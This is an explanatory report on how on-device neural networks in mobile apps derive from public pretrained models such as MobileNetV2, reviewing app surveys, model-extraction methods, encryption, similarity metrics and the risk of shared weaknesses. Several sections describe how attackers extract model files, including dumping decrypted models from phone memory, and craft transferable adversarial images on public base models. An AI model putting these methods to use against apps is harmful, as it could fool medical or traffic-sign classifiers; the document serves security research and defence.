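# How many deep learning models in mobile apps come from a few public pretrained models, and whether this gives unrelated apps the same weaknesses

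## How public models end up inside mobile apps

A mobile app that labels photos, reads text through the camera or blurs the background of a video call usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. The network can run on a server, with the app uploading the photo and waiting for an answer, or it can be stored and run on the phone itself, in which case it is called an on-device model. Training a network takes more data and computing power than most small developers have, so many start from one that Google or another organisation has already trained and published. Apps from unrelated companies can then contain the same network, or large parts of it. This worries security researchers because an attacker can also download the public network, look for inputs that fool it, and try those inputs on the apps.

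### What the model file contains

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer combines a block of numbers with its own stored numbers (the weights) and passes the result to the next layer. Training means running labelled examples through the network and gradually adjusting the weights until the answers are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, and a developer can save the network as a file and copy it like any other.

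According to *SoK*, a survey of the security of on-device AI (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model file contains the network's structure, its trained weights, the operations to perform, and a specification of the inputs and outputs. Labels or a vocabulary often come with the file.

One example is MobileNetV2, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2018. Google offers a version as a single downloadable file, mobilenet_v2.tflite. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, about 150,000 numbers in all. The output is 1,000 scores, one for each category, such as "jackfruit" or "syringe", in a research collection of labelled photos called ImageNet. An app that uses the model looks up the highest-scoring category in a list of labels and shows the user its name.

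The file needs a framework, the software that loads and runs a model. Google's framework was called TensorFlow Lite until September 2024, when the company renamed it LiteRT. The .tflite file format stayed the same, according to Google's *TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT* (2024). The old packages still work, according to Google's current documentation, but new features go only into LiteRT. Studies from before the change use the old name. Apple's framework is Core ML, and its files end in .mlmodel.

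Google said in the 2024 announcement that over 100,000 apps used its framework, and Google's *Build once, run everywhere* now gives a figure above 250,000. These are the company's own totals, and they include any app that runs models with the framework, regardless of which model it uses or where the model came from.

Developers have several reasons to do the work of fitting a network onto a phone. Google lists shorter delays, because data doesn't have to travel to a server and back, privacy, because personal data stays on the device, and the ability to work without an internet connection. Google DeepMind speakers, in a talk that AI Engineer published, added that the developer avoids paying for a server to process every photo. However, anyone who installs the app also gets the model file, and Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can take the app apart and extract that file.

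### Why few developers start from scratch

Image classifiers have millions of weights, and training one from scratch takes a lot of labelled data and computing power, according to *Retraining an Image Classifier*, a guide from TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building and training networks. The ImageNet collection used to train MobileNetV2 has 1.4 million images. Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *MobileNetV2*, trained the network on 16 graphics processors in parallel. A developer with a laptop and a few thousand photos of flowers can't realistically repeat that training.

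Designing a network that runs well on a phone is also hard. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first of a family of networks built for this purpose. They save computation mainly by splitting one step into two. An ordinary image-processing layer slides small filters across the picture and mixes all of its channels (at the start, the three colours) in the same step. A MobileNet layer first filters each channel separately and then mixes the channels pixel by pixel, which cuts the computation by a factor of eight or nine for a small loss of accuracy. The 2018 version has 3.4 million weights and classified an image in 75 milliseconds on one processor core of a Google Pixel 1 phone. Its first choice of ImageNet category was right 72% of the time. In the same comparison, NASNet-A was right 74% of the time but took 183 milliseconds. According to Hugging Face, Google's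 Gemma 3n, a language model for phones and other devices, processes images with a newer member of the family, a 300-million-weight MobileNet-V5.

A base model is a publicly released network, already trained on a large general dataset, that others build on. MobileNetV2 is a typical example. Developers mostly want its backbone, the part that turns an input into features, without the final task-specific layers. MobileNetV2's backbone reduces a photo to a list of 1,280 numbers, and a last layer converts that list into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

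The list of 1,280 numbers is useful for much more than sorting images into those 1,000 categories. The first layers of an image network respond to simple patterns found in almost any picture, and only the later layers become specific to the training data, as TensorFlow explains in a tutorial on telling cats from dogs. A backbone trained on images of things like syringes and jackfruit can therefore describe a tulip fairly well. Sandler and colleagues also reused theirs for other jobs, such as drawing boxes around objects and marking which pixels belong to which object.

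### Four routes into an app

Suppose a developer wants an app that can identify daisies, dandelions, roses, sunflowers and tulips in photos. Google uses these five flowers in several of its tutorials, so there are figures for each way of building the app.

The easiest way for a developer to add a model to an app is to use one that somebody else supplies. A software development kit, or SDK, is a package of ready-made code that a developer adds to an app, and an SDK model is a finished model that comes with a third-party SDK. For example, Google's ML Kit includes an image labeller that, according to Google, recognises more than 400 kinds of thing. Developers can use it without handling a model file or knowing which network is inside. Its labels are general, and include "flower" but not individual species. In an example from Google's *Create a custom model for your image classifier*, the stock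 labeller labels a picture of a flower as petals, flower, plant and sky. Google directs developers who need more specific labels to a custom model.

SDK models complicate any attempt to count models by opening up apps. ML Kit's labeller can come bundled in the app, but Google also lets developers leave it out and have Google Play Services, a separate system component on Android phones, download and store it. In that case many apps share one model and none of their packages contains it. (Google's ML Kit pages call these finished models "base models", which is a different use of the term from the one above.)

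The developer can also download a public model and use it unmodified. LiteRT's instructions are to place mobilenet_v2.tflite in the app's assets folder and add a few lines of code. The unmodified network is poor at recognising flowers. In a TensorFlow tutorial, its answers for the flower photos included "daisy" but also "coral fungus", "rapeseed" and "birdhouse", because the daisy is the only one of the five flowers that is an ImageNet category. This is not a problem for an app that only needs ImageNet categories. Two developers who use the same download unmodified ship exactly the same file.

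The developer has to adapt the model to recognize the other four flowers. The result is a derivative, a model that started from a base model's weights and was adapted to another task. The two ways to make a derivative differ in how much of the base model they leave unchanged.

Feature extraction means training only a new final layer and leaving the backbone unchanged. The developer replaces MobileNetV2's last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new one that has five. Each new output needs a weight for each of the 1,280 features plus one constant, which makes 6,405 numbers to train. The other 2,257,984, more than 99.7% of the total, keep the values Google published. In TensorFlow's tutorial, ten passes over 2,936 flower photos took little more than a minute, and the new model then named the flower correctly in about 90% of the 734 photos held back for checking. According to Google's *MediaPipe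 Model Maker*, a retrained model can recognise only the classes in the new data, so nothing visible in the app would suggest that its network once labelled syringes.

Fine-tuning means also retraining some or all of the backbone. TensorFlow's cats-and-dogs tutorial first trains a new final layer alone, then unfreezes the last 54 of the 154 layers in MobileNetV2's backbone and trains those too, with adjustments a tenth of the earlier size. Accuracy on the held-back photos rose from about 97.5% to 98.5%. The first 100 layers still have exactly the public weights, while the later layers started from the public weights and changed by an amount that depends on the data and the length of training. If a developer unfreezes the whole backbone, every layer may change, which makes the model's origin harder to prove.

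Researchers use these terms loosely. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) distinguishes fine-tuning from feature extraction but calls a model made by either method a "fine-tuned model", so a published count of fine-tuned models may well include models made by feature extraction.

Google's tools make feature extraction the easy choice. MediaPipe Model Maker, a package that retrains an image classifier in a few lines of code, trains only the new final layer unless the developer changes a setting. In Google's guide, training the flower recogniser takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, and the MobileNetV2 version is an 8.9-megabyte file. The package supports only four base models for this task, MobileNetV2 and three sizes of EfficientNet-Lite. The example code uses MobileNetV2, even though its accuracy in Google's own benchmark on the flower photos is 85.4%, compared with 91.3%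 for the smallest EfficientNet-Lite. A developer who copies the example and changes only the photos gets the same backbone as everyone else who does so. Finding out how many developers do this requires examining the apps themselves.

### Where the public models come from

For several years, Android developers' main source of pretrained models was TensorFlow Hub, a website where Google and outside researchers published them. Lam (2020), in *New tools for finding, training, and using custom machine learning models*, wrote on the Android developers' blog that TensorFlow Hub "should be your first port of call" if ML Kit did not suit a developer's needs, and named MobileNet and EfficientNet as the key models for images.

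TensorFlow Hub no longer exists as a separate site. In *TensorFlow Hub is moving to Kaggle Models*, Google told developers that old links would lead to Kaggle, its data science platform, and that existing code would keep working with files from there. The project's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, dates the switch to 15 November 2023. TensorFlow's *Models & datasets* now lists Kaggle Models first among model collections. Google's current LiteRT instructions direct developers to both Kaggle and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models from many publishers. Work on apps from 2020 to 2022 mostly dates from before the switch, and Huang and Chen, for instance, searched TensorFlow Hub for the originals of the models they found.

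### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For the flower app, it might be a photo of a daisy with many pixels made slightly lighter or darker. A person would still see a daisy, but the app would label it a tulip. Random changes would rarely cause this error, so the attacker has to work out which small changes will together produce a wrong answer. Huang and Chen also attacked apps that recognise skin cancer and traffic signs, where mistakes could do more harm than misnaming a flower.

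In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights. The attacker can therefore calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model towards a mistake, and then shift all the pixels accordingly. According to Huang and Chen, such attacks often succeed nearly every time, with changes too small to notice.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. The attacker can alter a photo, see how the answer changes, and improve the alteration step by step. The attacker can also use the answers to build a substitute model that behaves similarly, then attack the substitute with white-box methods. Both approaches need many queries, so limiting queries makes them less effective.

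Huang and Chen call the situation with on-device models grey-box because it falls between white-box and black-box. An attacker can extract the file and inspect the model's structure and weights, but a .tflite file is made for running a model, not training one, so Huang and Chen could not apply the usual white-box methods to it directly. They start instead with the base model, which the attacker can download in a form that allows the calculations those methods need.

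This works only if the adversarial example transfers, meaning that it also fools a model other than the one it was built on. An attacker who suspects that the flower app uses MobileNetV2 can prepare the altered daisy on the public copy, without using the app, and then show it to the app. An image prepared the same way might also work against a skin-cancer app with the same backbone. The attack might also fail against both apps, because each developer has trained a new final layer and perhaps changed part of the backbone. The outcome depends on how much of the public model's original computation is left.

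If many apps share a backbone and attacks on it transfer well, the apps form a monoculture, a group of systems so alike in some component that one fault makes many of them fail together. The tutorials make reuse convenient, but that doesn't establish either condition. We also need to know how often the models in apps people install are public models or derivatives of them, and whether an input that fools one app also fools unrelated apps with the same base model.

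## Finding and counting models in Android and iOS apps

App stores don't list the neural networks inside an app, so researchers count them by downloading thousands of apps, unpacking them and searching the files. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, developed the basic method on Android apps from 2018, and later teams adapted it. Every step of the search misses some models, and each team chose for itself where to look. The share of Android apps in which they found models ranges from about one in 600 to one in 30.

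### Choosing and unpacking the apps

Xu and colleagues collected the 500 most downloaded free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories in June and September 2018, 16,500 apps each time. *Smart at what cost?* (Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2021) collected up to 500 top free apps per category on 14 February 2020 and 4 April 2021. Google Play offers different apps to different phones and countries, so the study's crawler imitated a Samsung S10 with a British account. The 16,653 apps in the second crawl were the most popular 0.6% of the store. A few apps account for most downloads, so a sample like this covers much of what people have on their phones, but it leaves out nearly all the other apps in the store, including all paid ones.

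Other teams searched more widely. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covered 12,711 trending and new apps from Google Play and 34,042 recently updated ones from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) covered 62,822 apps from Google Play categories where image processing is likely, such as photography and shopping. Huang and Chen ran a similar search of 63,112 apps a year later. Li, Dang and colleagues ran the largest search, in *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications*. It took two months and covered 7,259,232 Android apps in AndroZoo, a research archive that also keeps older versions of the same apps.

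An Android app comes as an APK, which is a zip archive. Standard tools such as Apktool can open it and recover the app's code, libraries and assets folder, where the flower app from the previous section would keep its .tflite file. When Almeida and colleagues crawled Google Play in 2021, APKs were limited to 100 megabytes, but developers could supply more material in companion files. The researchers downloaded all of those too and found no models in them. They also repeated the crawl while imitating a phone three Android generations older, and found no sign that developers were sending different models to different phones. Opening the APK was therefore enough to find the models that Google Play itself delivered in 2021.

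Searching an app's APK misses models that reach the phone some other way. An app can download a model from the developer's server after installation, and Google Play Services can supply ML Kit's models. Sun and colleagues judged it impractical to catch such downloads directly, because that would mean installing tens of thousands of apps and using each one until it downloaded its model. Instead, they counted apps that contained machine learning software but no model, and found 109, of which 45 came from Google Play. By comparison, 178 of the Google Play apps they studied contained a model. The 109 are at best a rough guide to how many apps download models. The count leaves out apps that ship one model and download another, and it may include apps with a leftover library they never use.

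### Detecting a framework

The next step is to find out which apps run neural networks. Xu and colleagues looked for frameworks first, because most developers use an existing framework instead of writing their own software to run a network. Many frameworks sit in the app as native libraries, which are files of compiled code that end in .so. These files still contain some readable text, which can identify the framework. For instance, libraries that use TensorFlow always contained the string "TF_AllocateTensor". For frameworks that offer only a Java interface, the team converted the app's code into a readable form and searched it for the names of classes and methods, such as MultiLayerConfiguration, a class used by almost every app built on the framework DeepLearning4J.

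Their tool recognised 16 frameworks this way. It also searched the libraries for general terms such as "neural network" and "convolution" to find apps whose developers had written their own software, and the team checked the hits by hand. Of the 211 apps they counted in September 2018, 34 used none of the known frameworks.

Two later teams measured how many apps their keyword searches missed. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on 219 apps with machine learning and 219 without. It raised no false alarms but missed 30 of the 219 apps with machine learning, or 14%, all of which used frameworks that weren't on its list. (The paper gives the miss rate as 6.8%, which is 30 out of all 438 apps.) Li and colleagues missed 37 of 225, or 16%, mainly because they had dropped ambiguous search terms such as .prototxt, a file extension that may indicate a neural network or ordinary settings. False alarms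 were rare in both studies, so counts made this way are more likely to be too low than too high.

Finding a framework in an app doesn't prove that the app uses it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an app that never calls its framework would still count as a deep learning app.

### Finding the model files and checking them

Researchers need an app's model file to compare the model with a public one. Huang and colleagues in 2021, and then Huang and Chen, looked only for files with names typical of TensorFlow Lite models. Almeida and colleagues checked file names against a list of 69 known model formats.

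Developers don't always follow the naming conventions for model files. When Sun and colleagues looked through 100 machine learning apps by hand, 24 had no clear naming scheme. Some TensorFlow Lite models ended in .tfl or .lite, and some files had names like "3_class_model" with no ending. Among the model files the team found on Google Play, the most common endings were the uninformative .bin (318 files) and .model (175). Only 83 ended in .tflite. The team therefore also accepted files with other names if they were in a folder called something like "models". It then removed files of 8 kilobytes or less, files with implausible endings such as .jpg, and files from apps with no machine learning library. The team manually checked 100 files from Google Play and 100 from the Chinese stores, and found that 97% and 91% were models.

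A broad search picks up many files that aren't usable models, so the candidates need checking. Almeida and colleagues looked inside each file for a signature that its framework writes there. A TensorFlow Lite model, whatever its file name, has the characters "TFL3" at a fixed position near the start. Huang and colleagues also ran each model on random data. For the flower app, this would mean feeding in 150,000 random pixel values and checking that five scores come out. The scores, though meaningless themselves, would show that the file is complete and that the framework can read every layer, which any later comparison with a public model requires.

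Both checks discard encrypted models, whose bytes look random until the app decrypts them in memory. They also discard models in private formats that no public tool can open.

In the first survey, Xu and colleagues found 211 apps that appeared to use deep learning, but could extract models from only 71 of them. They extracted 176 models and could analyse 98, which came from 42 apps, so four out of five apps contributed nothing to the analysis of models. By April 2021, Almeida and colleagues could get working models out of 342 of the 377 apps in which they found machine learning libraries, or 91%. The spread of TensorFlow Lite, whose format is public and easy to open, probably helped a lot.

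### Protected models

Developers can hide a model by obfuscating or encrypting it. Obfuscation removes meaningful text, such as layer names, but anyone can still run the file. Encryption makes the file unreadable without a key. Of 120 models whose protection Xu and colleagues could determine in 2018, 47 were obfuscated, and 23 of those were also encrypted. Obfuscation alone can disrupt a comparison with public models that relies on layer names, which is why Huang and Chen recommend it to developers.

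Xu's team counted a model as encrypted if the framework could not read it. Sun and colleagues objected that a file may be unreadable because its format is unusual, so they measured entropy, which is how random a file's bytes are on a scale from 0 to 8. Ordinary model files in their sample mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored very close to 8. They set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and checked file types to exclude compressed files, which also look random.

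By this test, 602 of the 1,468 apps with models (41%) did not protect them. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%. On Google Play, 26% of the machine learning apps had protected models, compared with 59% on Tencent My App and 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. More than 79% of apps with software from SenseTime, a Chinese company that sells face recognition, had protected models. The figure was around 20% for apps using TensorFlow or ncnn, a framework from the Chinese company Tencent.

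The surveys can't examine encrypted models, but a determined attacker can often extract them. The app has to decrypt the model to use it, so a readable copy exists in the phone's memory at some point. Sun's team ran apps on a phone with a tool that watched for large blocks of memory and copied each one just before the app released it. They then searched the copies for signs of a model, such as "TFL3" or layer names like "conv1". They report that this worked for 66% of the apps with protected models. Eighteen distinct models recovered this way were used in 347 apps.

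Most of the extracted models were commercial products for tasks such as recognising faces, reading bank cards, and checking that the camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph. A survey that reads only unprotected files will therefore miss many models from specialist vendors, which could bias its estimate of the share of models that come from public ones. If vendors train their own networks more often than ordinary developers do, the estimate will be too high. But a vendor could also start from a public model and encrypt the result, so the direction of the bias isn't certain.

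### How many apps contain a model

The table below compares the main counts, including an Android count and an iOS count from *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023). Sun and colleagues don't date their crawl, but Almeida and colleagues place it between September 2018 and June 2020.

| Study | Apps collected | Apps examined | Apps counted | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
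| Xu and colleagues | June 2018 | 16,500 top free apps, Google Play | 166 with deep learning (1.0%) | – |
| Xu and colleagues | September 2018 | 16,500 top free apps, Google Play | 211 with deep learning (1.3%) | 176, of which 98 analysable |
| Sun and colleagues | September 2018 to June 2020 (estimate) | 46,753 apps, Google Play and two Chinese stores | 1,468 with models (3.1%) | 6,522 |
| Almeida and colleagues | 14 February 2020 | over 16,000 top free apps, Google Play | 236 with machine learning (about 1.4%) | 821 |
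| Almeida and colleagues | 4 April 2021 | 16,653 top free apps, Google Play | 377 with machine learning libraries (2.3%) | 1,666 |
| Huang and colleagues | by 2021 (year of publication) | 62,822 apps in image-related categories, Google Play | 101 with TensorFlow Lite models (0.16%) | 267 |
| Li and colleagues | apps released up to 2021 | 7,259,232 apps in AndroZoo | 56,682 with on-device or cloud AI (0.78%) | 23,466 compared with public models |
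| Huang and Chen | by 2022 (year of publication) | 63,112 apps in image-related categories, Google Play | 394 with TensorFlow Lite models (0.62%) | 1,345 |
| Hu and colleagues, Android | by 30 September 2022 | 26,346 apps, Google Play | 423 with models (1.6%) | – |
| Hu and colleagues, iOS | by 30 September 2022 | 2,907 apps, partly chosen because models were likely | 334 with models (not an adoption rate) | 1,883 |

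The model totals count files, so a model that appears in a hundred apps counts a hundred times.

Much of the spread in the percentages comes from how popular the sampled apps are. In Xu and colleagues' September 2018 sample, the typical deep learning app had 5 million downloads and the typical other app had 100,000. The deep learning apps made up 1.3% of the sample but 11.9% of its downloads. A survey of top apps will therefore find a higher rate than a survey of the whole store. Li and colleagues searched the broadest collection, AndroZoo, and found a rate of 0.78%. Excluding apps that only send data to a cloud service, which were 23.4% of the total, lowers the rate to about 0.6%. The rate is also low because AndroZoo includes apps from years when hardly any had a neural network. Li's team found that the share of new apps with AI grew slowly until 2018 and then rose sharply up to 2021.

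The share of downloads is arguably more useful than the share of apps for judging the effect of an attack, because even one or two per cent of apps can include some that a large part of the public has installed.

The choice of frameworks makes a similar difference. Only 31 of the 211 deep learning apps in September 2018 used TensorFlow Lite. If Xu's team had searched only for that framework, they would have reported deep learning in 0.19% of apps instead of 1.3%. Huang and colleagues searched only for TensorFlow Lite, and their 0.16% is the lowest figure in the table, even though they chose categories where models were likely.

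Huang and Chen used nearly the same rule and found four times as many apps. Their crawl was probably later, and the two papers name different categories as examples, so the samples may not be comparable. Most of the additional files were copies of models from one Google toolkit, Mobile Vision, so the number of apps grew much faster than the variety of models in them.

The high figure from Sun and colleagues reflects the Chinese stores. They found models in 1.4% of apps on Google Play, in line with other surveys from around that time, but in 3.6% on 360 Mobile Assistant and 7.3% on Tencent My App.

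Counts also depend on whether a study includes apps that run machine learning on a server. In April 2021, Almeida and colleagues found 524 apps that called machine learning services from Google or Amazon, more than the 377 that contained machine learning libraries. A count of on-device models excludes these calls and calls to a developer's private server, which the search could not detect.

The surveys of top free apps by Xu's and Almeida's teams are similar enough to show a trend. Both took up to 500 apps per category from Google Play, and Almeida's team used Xu's method of searching native code. The share of apps with machine learning rose from 1.0% in June 2018 to 1.3% in September 2018, about 1.4% in February 2020 and 2.3% in April 2021. The number of models roughly doubled, from 821 in February 2020 to 1,666 in April 2021. Xu's team also found that, among the apps in both of its 2018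 lists, 48 added deep learning over the three months and 5 dropped it.

### Which frameworks the apps use

In September 2018, 51 of Xu and colleagues' 211 deep learning apps used TensorFlow, the most common framework. TensorFlow Lite was in 31, up from 12 in June, and ncnn was in 28. Almeida and colleagues found that TensorFlow Lite accounted for 81.6% of models in February 2020 and 86.2% in April 2021. Most of the other 2021 models were in the format of Caffe (10.6%) or ncnn (2.8%), and only five of the 1,666 models were in TensorFlow's. Almeida and colleagues were surprised that Caffe was still so widely used, since its successor had replaced it in 2017, and that the number of Caffe models had grown by 69% since the previous crawl.

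The rise from 15% to 86% exaggerates the change, because the 2018 figures are shares of apps, while the later ones are shares of the models that the researchers managed to extract and run. The later figures therefore leave out frameworks whose models are hard to open.

TensorFlow Lite had a smaller share in other samples. Li and colleagues looked at apps from all years up to 2021 that used exactly one framework or AI service, and found that TensorFlow Lite was still the most common but accounted for only 41.5% of them, far below 86%. Hu and colleagues examined the Android versions of their 334 iOS apps in 2022 and classified 48% of the models as TensorFlow, 21% as TensorFlow Lite and 17% as customised formats. This is hard to reconcile with Almeida's result a year earlier, which came from almost the same number of models (1,666, compared with Hu's 1,642). Hu's sample favours apps that exist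 on both platforms, and a few apps with dozens of models each can change the shares a lot, but this may not explain the whole difference.

Sun and colleagues found so few apps using TensorFlow Lite in Chinese stores that they put it under "other" in their protection figures. For face checks, the apps they studied mostly used software from SenseTime or the Caffe family. Studies limited to TensorFlow Lite can therefore give a fair picture of popular Google Play apps from about 2020 on, but not of Android apps in general.

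Most of the models process images, whatever the framework. In April 2021, almost 90% of the models in Almeida's survey were for vision, most commonly object detection. This is why research on attacks deals almost entirely with altered images.

### What we know about iOS

iPhone apps are harder to collect because Apple doesn't make app files readily available to outsiders. Hu and colleagues wrote scripts that acted like a person downloading free apps to an emulated iPhone, and then extracted the files with a separate tool. By 30 September 2022 they had 2,907 apps from three sources:

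- 2,312 top free apps across 25 categories, of which 190 contained models (8.2%).
- 205 apps found by searching the store for features that usually need a neural network, such as photo enhancement and barcode scanning. Of these, 40 contained models (20%).
- 390 iOS versions of Android apps that were already known to contain models. Of these, 104 contained models (27%).

The 334 apps are 11.5% of the collection, but we can't use that share to estimate how common on-device models are on iPhones, because the researchers picked a fifth of the apps for being likely to have one. The usable figure is the 8.2% for top free apps. It is well above the 2.3% that Almeida's team found among top Android apps, but the two aren't quite comparable, because the iOS crawl was later and concentrated on more popular apps, taking fewer than 100 per category on average, against up to 500 on Android.

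Hu's team identified models by looking for the file extensions of 15 frameworks and running each candidate on random data, which left 1,883 working models. Half of the 334 apps had two models or fewer, but the photo editor Facetune2 had 160, a similar app called Gradient had 95 and Video Star had 51. These three apps supplied about 16% of the models, so any percentage of "iOS models" partly reflects a few photo and video editors.

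The researchers identified the framework of 1,744 of the models. The most common were Apple's Core ML with 638 models (36.6%), TensorFlow Lite with 400 (22.9%) and TensorFlow with 335 (19.2%).

Core ML's lead makes it harder to trace models back to a public original. According to Hu and colleagues, outsiders can read the structure of a Core ML model but have great difficulty extracting its trained weights. Many unrelated networks have the same structure because developers can train a published design from scratch, so matching weights are much better evidence of copying.

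Hu's team worked around this when they compared iOS models with Android ones. Where possible, they converted the Android model to Core ML's format and checked whether the result matched the iOS model. Where conversion failed, they gave the same inputs to two models with the same structure and treated them as the same model only if the outputs were exactly equal. This is a reasonable test for identical models, but it can't detect partial reuse. Two flower apps could share all of MobileNetV2's backbone and still give different outputs, because each has its own final layer.

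### The same app on two platforms

Hu and colleagues found that only 332 of the 1,883 iOS models (17.6%) had an identical counterpart in the Android version of the same app. In 270 of these cases, both versions used the same framework. In the other 62, the Android app had a TensorFlow Lite model and the iOS app had the same network converted to Core ML. A researcher or an attacker can read the weights of those 62 models from the Android copy, but this works for only about a tenth of the 638 Core ML models.

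In only 22 of the 334 app pairs did all the Android version's models match the iOS version's, and in another 21 some of them did. In 125 pairs the two versions had entirely different models, and in 68 the Android version had none.

Three experienced app developers then went through 62 pairs by hand to find out what had happened to 226 iOS models on Android:

- For 58 models, the Android app used a different on-device model for the same job. Hello Pal, an app for meeting people abroad, detected faces with SenseTime's software on iOS and with Google's on Android.
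- For 55, the Android app didn't have the feature.
- 45 were the same on both platforms. TikTok used the same models to detect faces and estimate ages.
- For 34, the Android app used a cloud service.
- For 24, the Android app had an obfuscated or encrypted model.
- The developers couldn't determine what had replaced the remaining 10.

The 24 hidden models give a rough idea of what the Android surveys miss. For example, the photo enhancer EnhanceFox had readable model files on iOS but obfuscated ones on Android, where a search for standard files could easily have missed them.

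The question of a monoculture depends more on whether the models in unrelated companies' iOS apps derive from the same public models. Hu and colleagues did test for this when they compared each model with public models from TensorFlow Hub, first by structure and then by weights. But they used the matches only to identify what each model was for and did not report how many of the models were fine-tuned, so the paper has no iOS figure to compare with the Android percentages.

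## Deciding whether a model derives from a public one

Two networks can have the same architecture, meaning the same layers in the same order, but share no weights. The design of Google's MobileNetV2 is public, so a company with enough photos can build the same layers and train them itself from random initial weights. The resulting network would have different weights from Google's and would not be a derivative. The app surveys used several tests to look for derivatives, some based on architecture and some on weights, and their percentages depend heavily on which test they chose.

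### Checksums

The simplest test is to compare checksums, which are short codes calculated from all the bytes in a file. Identical files always have the same checksum, and different files almost never do. Almeida and colleagues calculated one for each model with a standard method called MD5. Some frameworks, such as Caffe, keep the structure and the weights in separate files, so the team checked both.

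Comparing checksums works well for unmodified copies, but changing a single weight gives a completely different checksum. The flower app's checksum would look nothing like the public file's, even though the app contains Google's entire backbone. Saving a network in another format also changes the checksum, so this test would miss the 62 converted networks that Hu and colleagues matched between Android and iOS.

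Almeida's team therefore also calculated a checksum for each layer. Two flower apps with the same frozen backbone would match in every layer except the new ones at the end. The team reported how many models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model, and how many differed from another model in no more than three layers. Matching layers are strong evidence of a common origin, because two separate training runs almost never produce exactly the same weights for a whole layer.

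However, the team compared the app models only with one another, not with a collection of public models. If only one app in the sample used a particular base model, its model had nothing to match. A match between two apps also does not show which base model they started from, or whether one developer copied the other's file.

### Comparing structure

Huang and colleagues compared app models directly with public ones, using the 91 models they found on TensorFlow Hub. Their method first turns each layer into a line of text. One layer of a MobileNetV1 model becomes:

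`MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6,[1,112,112,32],uint8`

The first part is the layer's name. The numbers in brackets give the shape of its output, here one image at a time, as a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 32 values at each. The last part is the data type, here whole numbers from 0 to 255. Two layers match only if all three parts are the same.

The method then looks for the longest common subsequence of the two models, which is the longest series of layers that appears in both in the same order, skipping any layers in between that don't match. The score is

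structural similarity = 2 × L_match / L_total

where L_match is the number of layers in that series and L_total is the number of layers in both models added together. Suppose one model has the layers A B C D E and another has A B X D E. Four layers match, so the score is 2 × 4 / 10, or 80%.

A year later, Huang and Chen kept the encoding but changed the formula. They used the edit distance (LD), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one list of layers into the other:

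structural similarity = (L_total − LD) / L_total

L_total is again the number of layers in both models combined. Replacing C with X takes one edit, so the same two models now score (10 − 1) / 10, or 90%.

The formulas give the same score when one model only has extra layers. They give different scores when layers are replaced, because the first formula in effect counts each replacement twice, once in each model, and the second counts it once. Two models of equal length with no layer in common score 0% on the first formula and 50% on the second, although Huang and Chen describe their scale as running from 0 to 1.

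With either formula, the result depends on which public models are searched. In the 2021 study, Huang's team kept only the most similar TensorFlow Hub model for each app model. If a developer had started from a model published elsewhere, the true base model might not have been among the candidates. The search would then return a similar model that wasn't the base, or no model above the similarity threshold.

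### Comparing weights

When a pair scores at least 80% on structure, both studies go on to compare the weights. They take the layers in the same position in each model and subtract one set of weights from the other. If every difference is zero, the layers count as identical. Then

parametric similarity = longest unbroken run of identical layers / all layers

Developers usually retrain only the later layers, so the length of the run shows where the retraining began. Huang and Chen needed to know this because their attack builds a model that imitates how the developer adapted the public one.

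Their example is a MobileNetV2 with 156 layers, 154 of them in the backbone. They froze the backbone and trained only the new layers at the end, which gives a parametric similarity of 154/156, or 98.7%. The table below applies the formulas to this case and to four other ways a developer might have produced a MobileNetV2 for an app. It assumes that the developer kept the original layer names, image size and data type, and that any new model differs from the public one in the last two layers.

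| How the developer made the model | Whole-file checksum | Structural similarity (2021 formula) | Structural similarity (2022 formula) | Parametric similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded it and changed nothing | Same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained only the new final layers | Different | 98.7% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Also retrained the top 60 backbone layers | Different | 98.7% | 99.4% | 60.3% |
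| Retrained every layer | Different | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Trained the same architecture from scratch | Different | 98.7% | 99.4% | 0% |

(MobileNetV2 has some layers without weights, such as those that add two sets of features together. Training can't change these layers, and Huang and Chen don't explain how they count them. If they count as identical, the last two rows would have a parametric similarity of about 1%.)

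Structural similarity is the same for every model in the table except the unmodified copy, so it doesn't indicate whether the developer used Google's weights. Parametric similarity separates light retraining from heavy retraining. But the models in the last two rows have the same scores on every test, even though the first derives from Google's model and the second uses only its design.

An attacker who works from the public copy may still be able to use Google's weights to approximate those of a model fully retrained from them, but a network trained from scratch shares only the public model's design.

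Neither study sets a minimum parametric similarity for calling a model fine-tuned, so a MobileNetV2 trained from scratch could be counted as fine-tuned. Huang's team was stricter when linking two app models to each other, and required both scores to be above 80%. Miscounting is less likely in the 2021 count, because the team reports that the app models always had some layers with the same weights as their public match. Training from scratch is also expensive, so it is probably rare among small developers and more likely at a large company with its own photo collection.

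Parametric similarity also counts every layer equally, however many parameters it has. MobileNetV2's original final layer has 1,281,000 parameters, or 36% of the network, but replacing it barely lowers the similarity. The score is a reasonable measure of how much of the backbone is left, but "98.7% similar" doesn't mean that 98.7% of Google's parameters are still there.

### What the 80% threshold means

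Both Android studies count an app model as using a public model's structure when the two models' structural similarity reaches 80%, and Hu and colleagues adopted the same threshold for iOS. The Android studies calculate similarity with different formulas, so the threshold is stricter in one than in the other. For two models of equal length, the 2021 formula allows 20% of the layers to differ (31 of 156, for example), while the 2022 formula, read literally, allows 40% (62 of 156).

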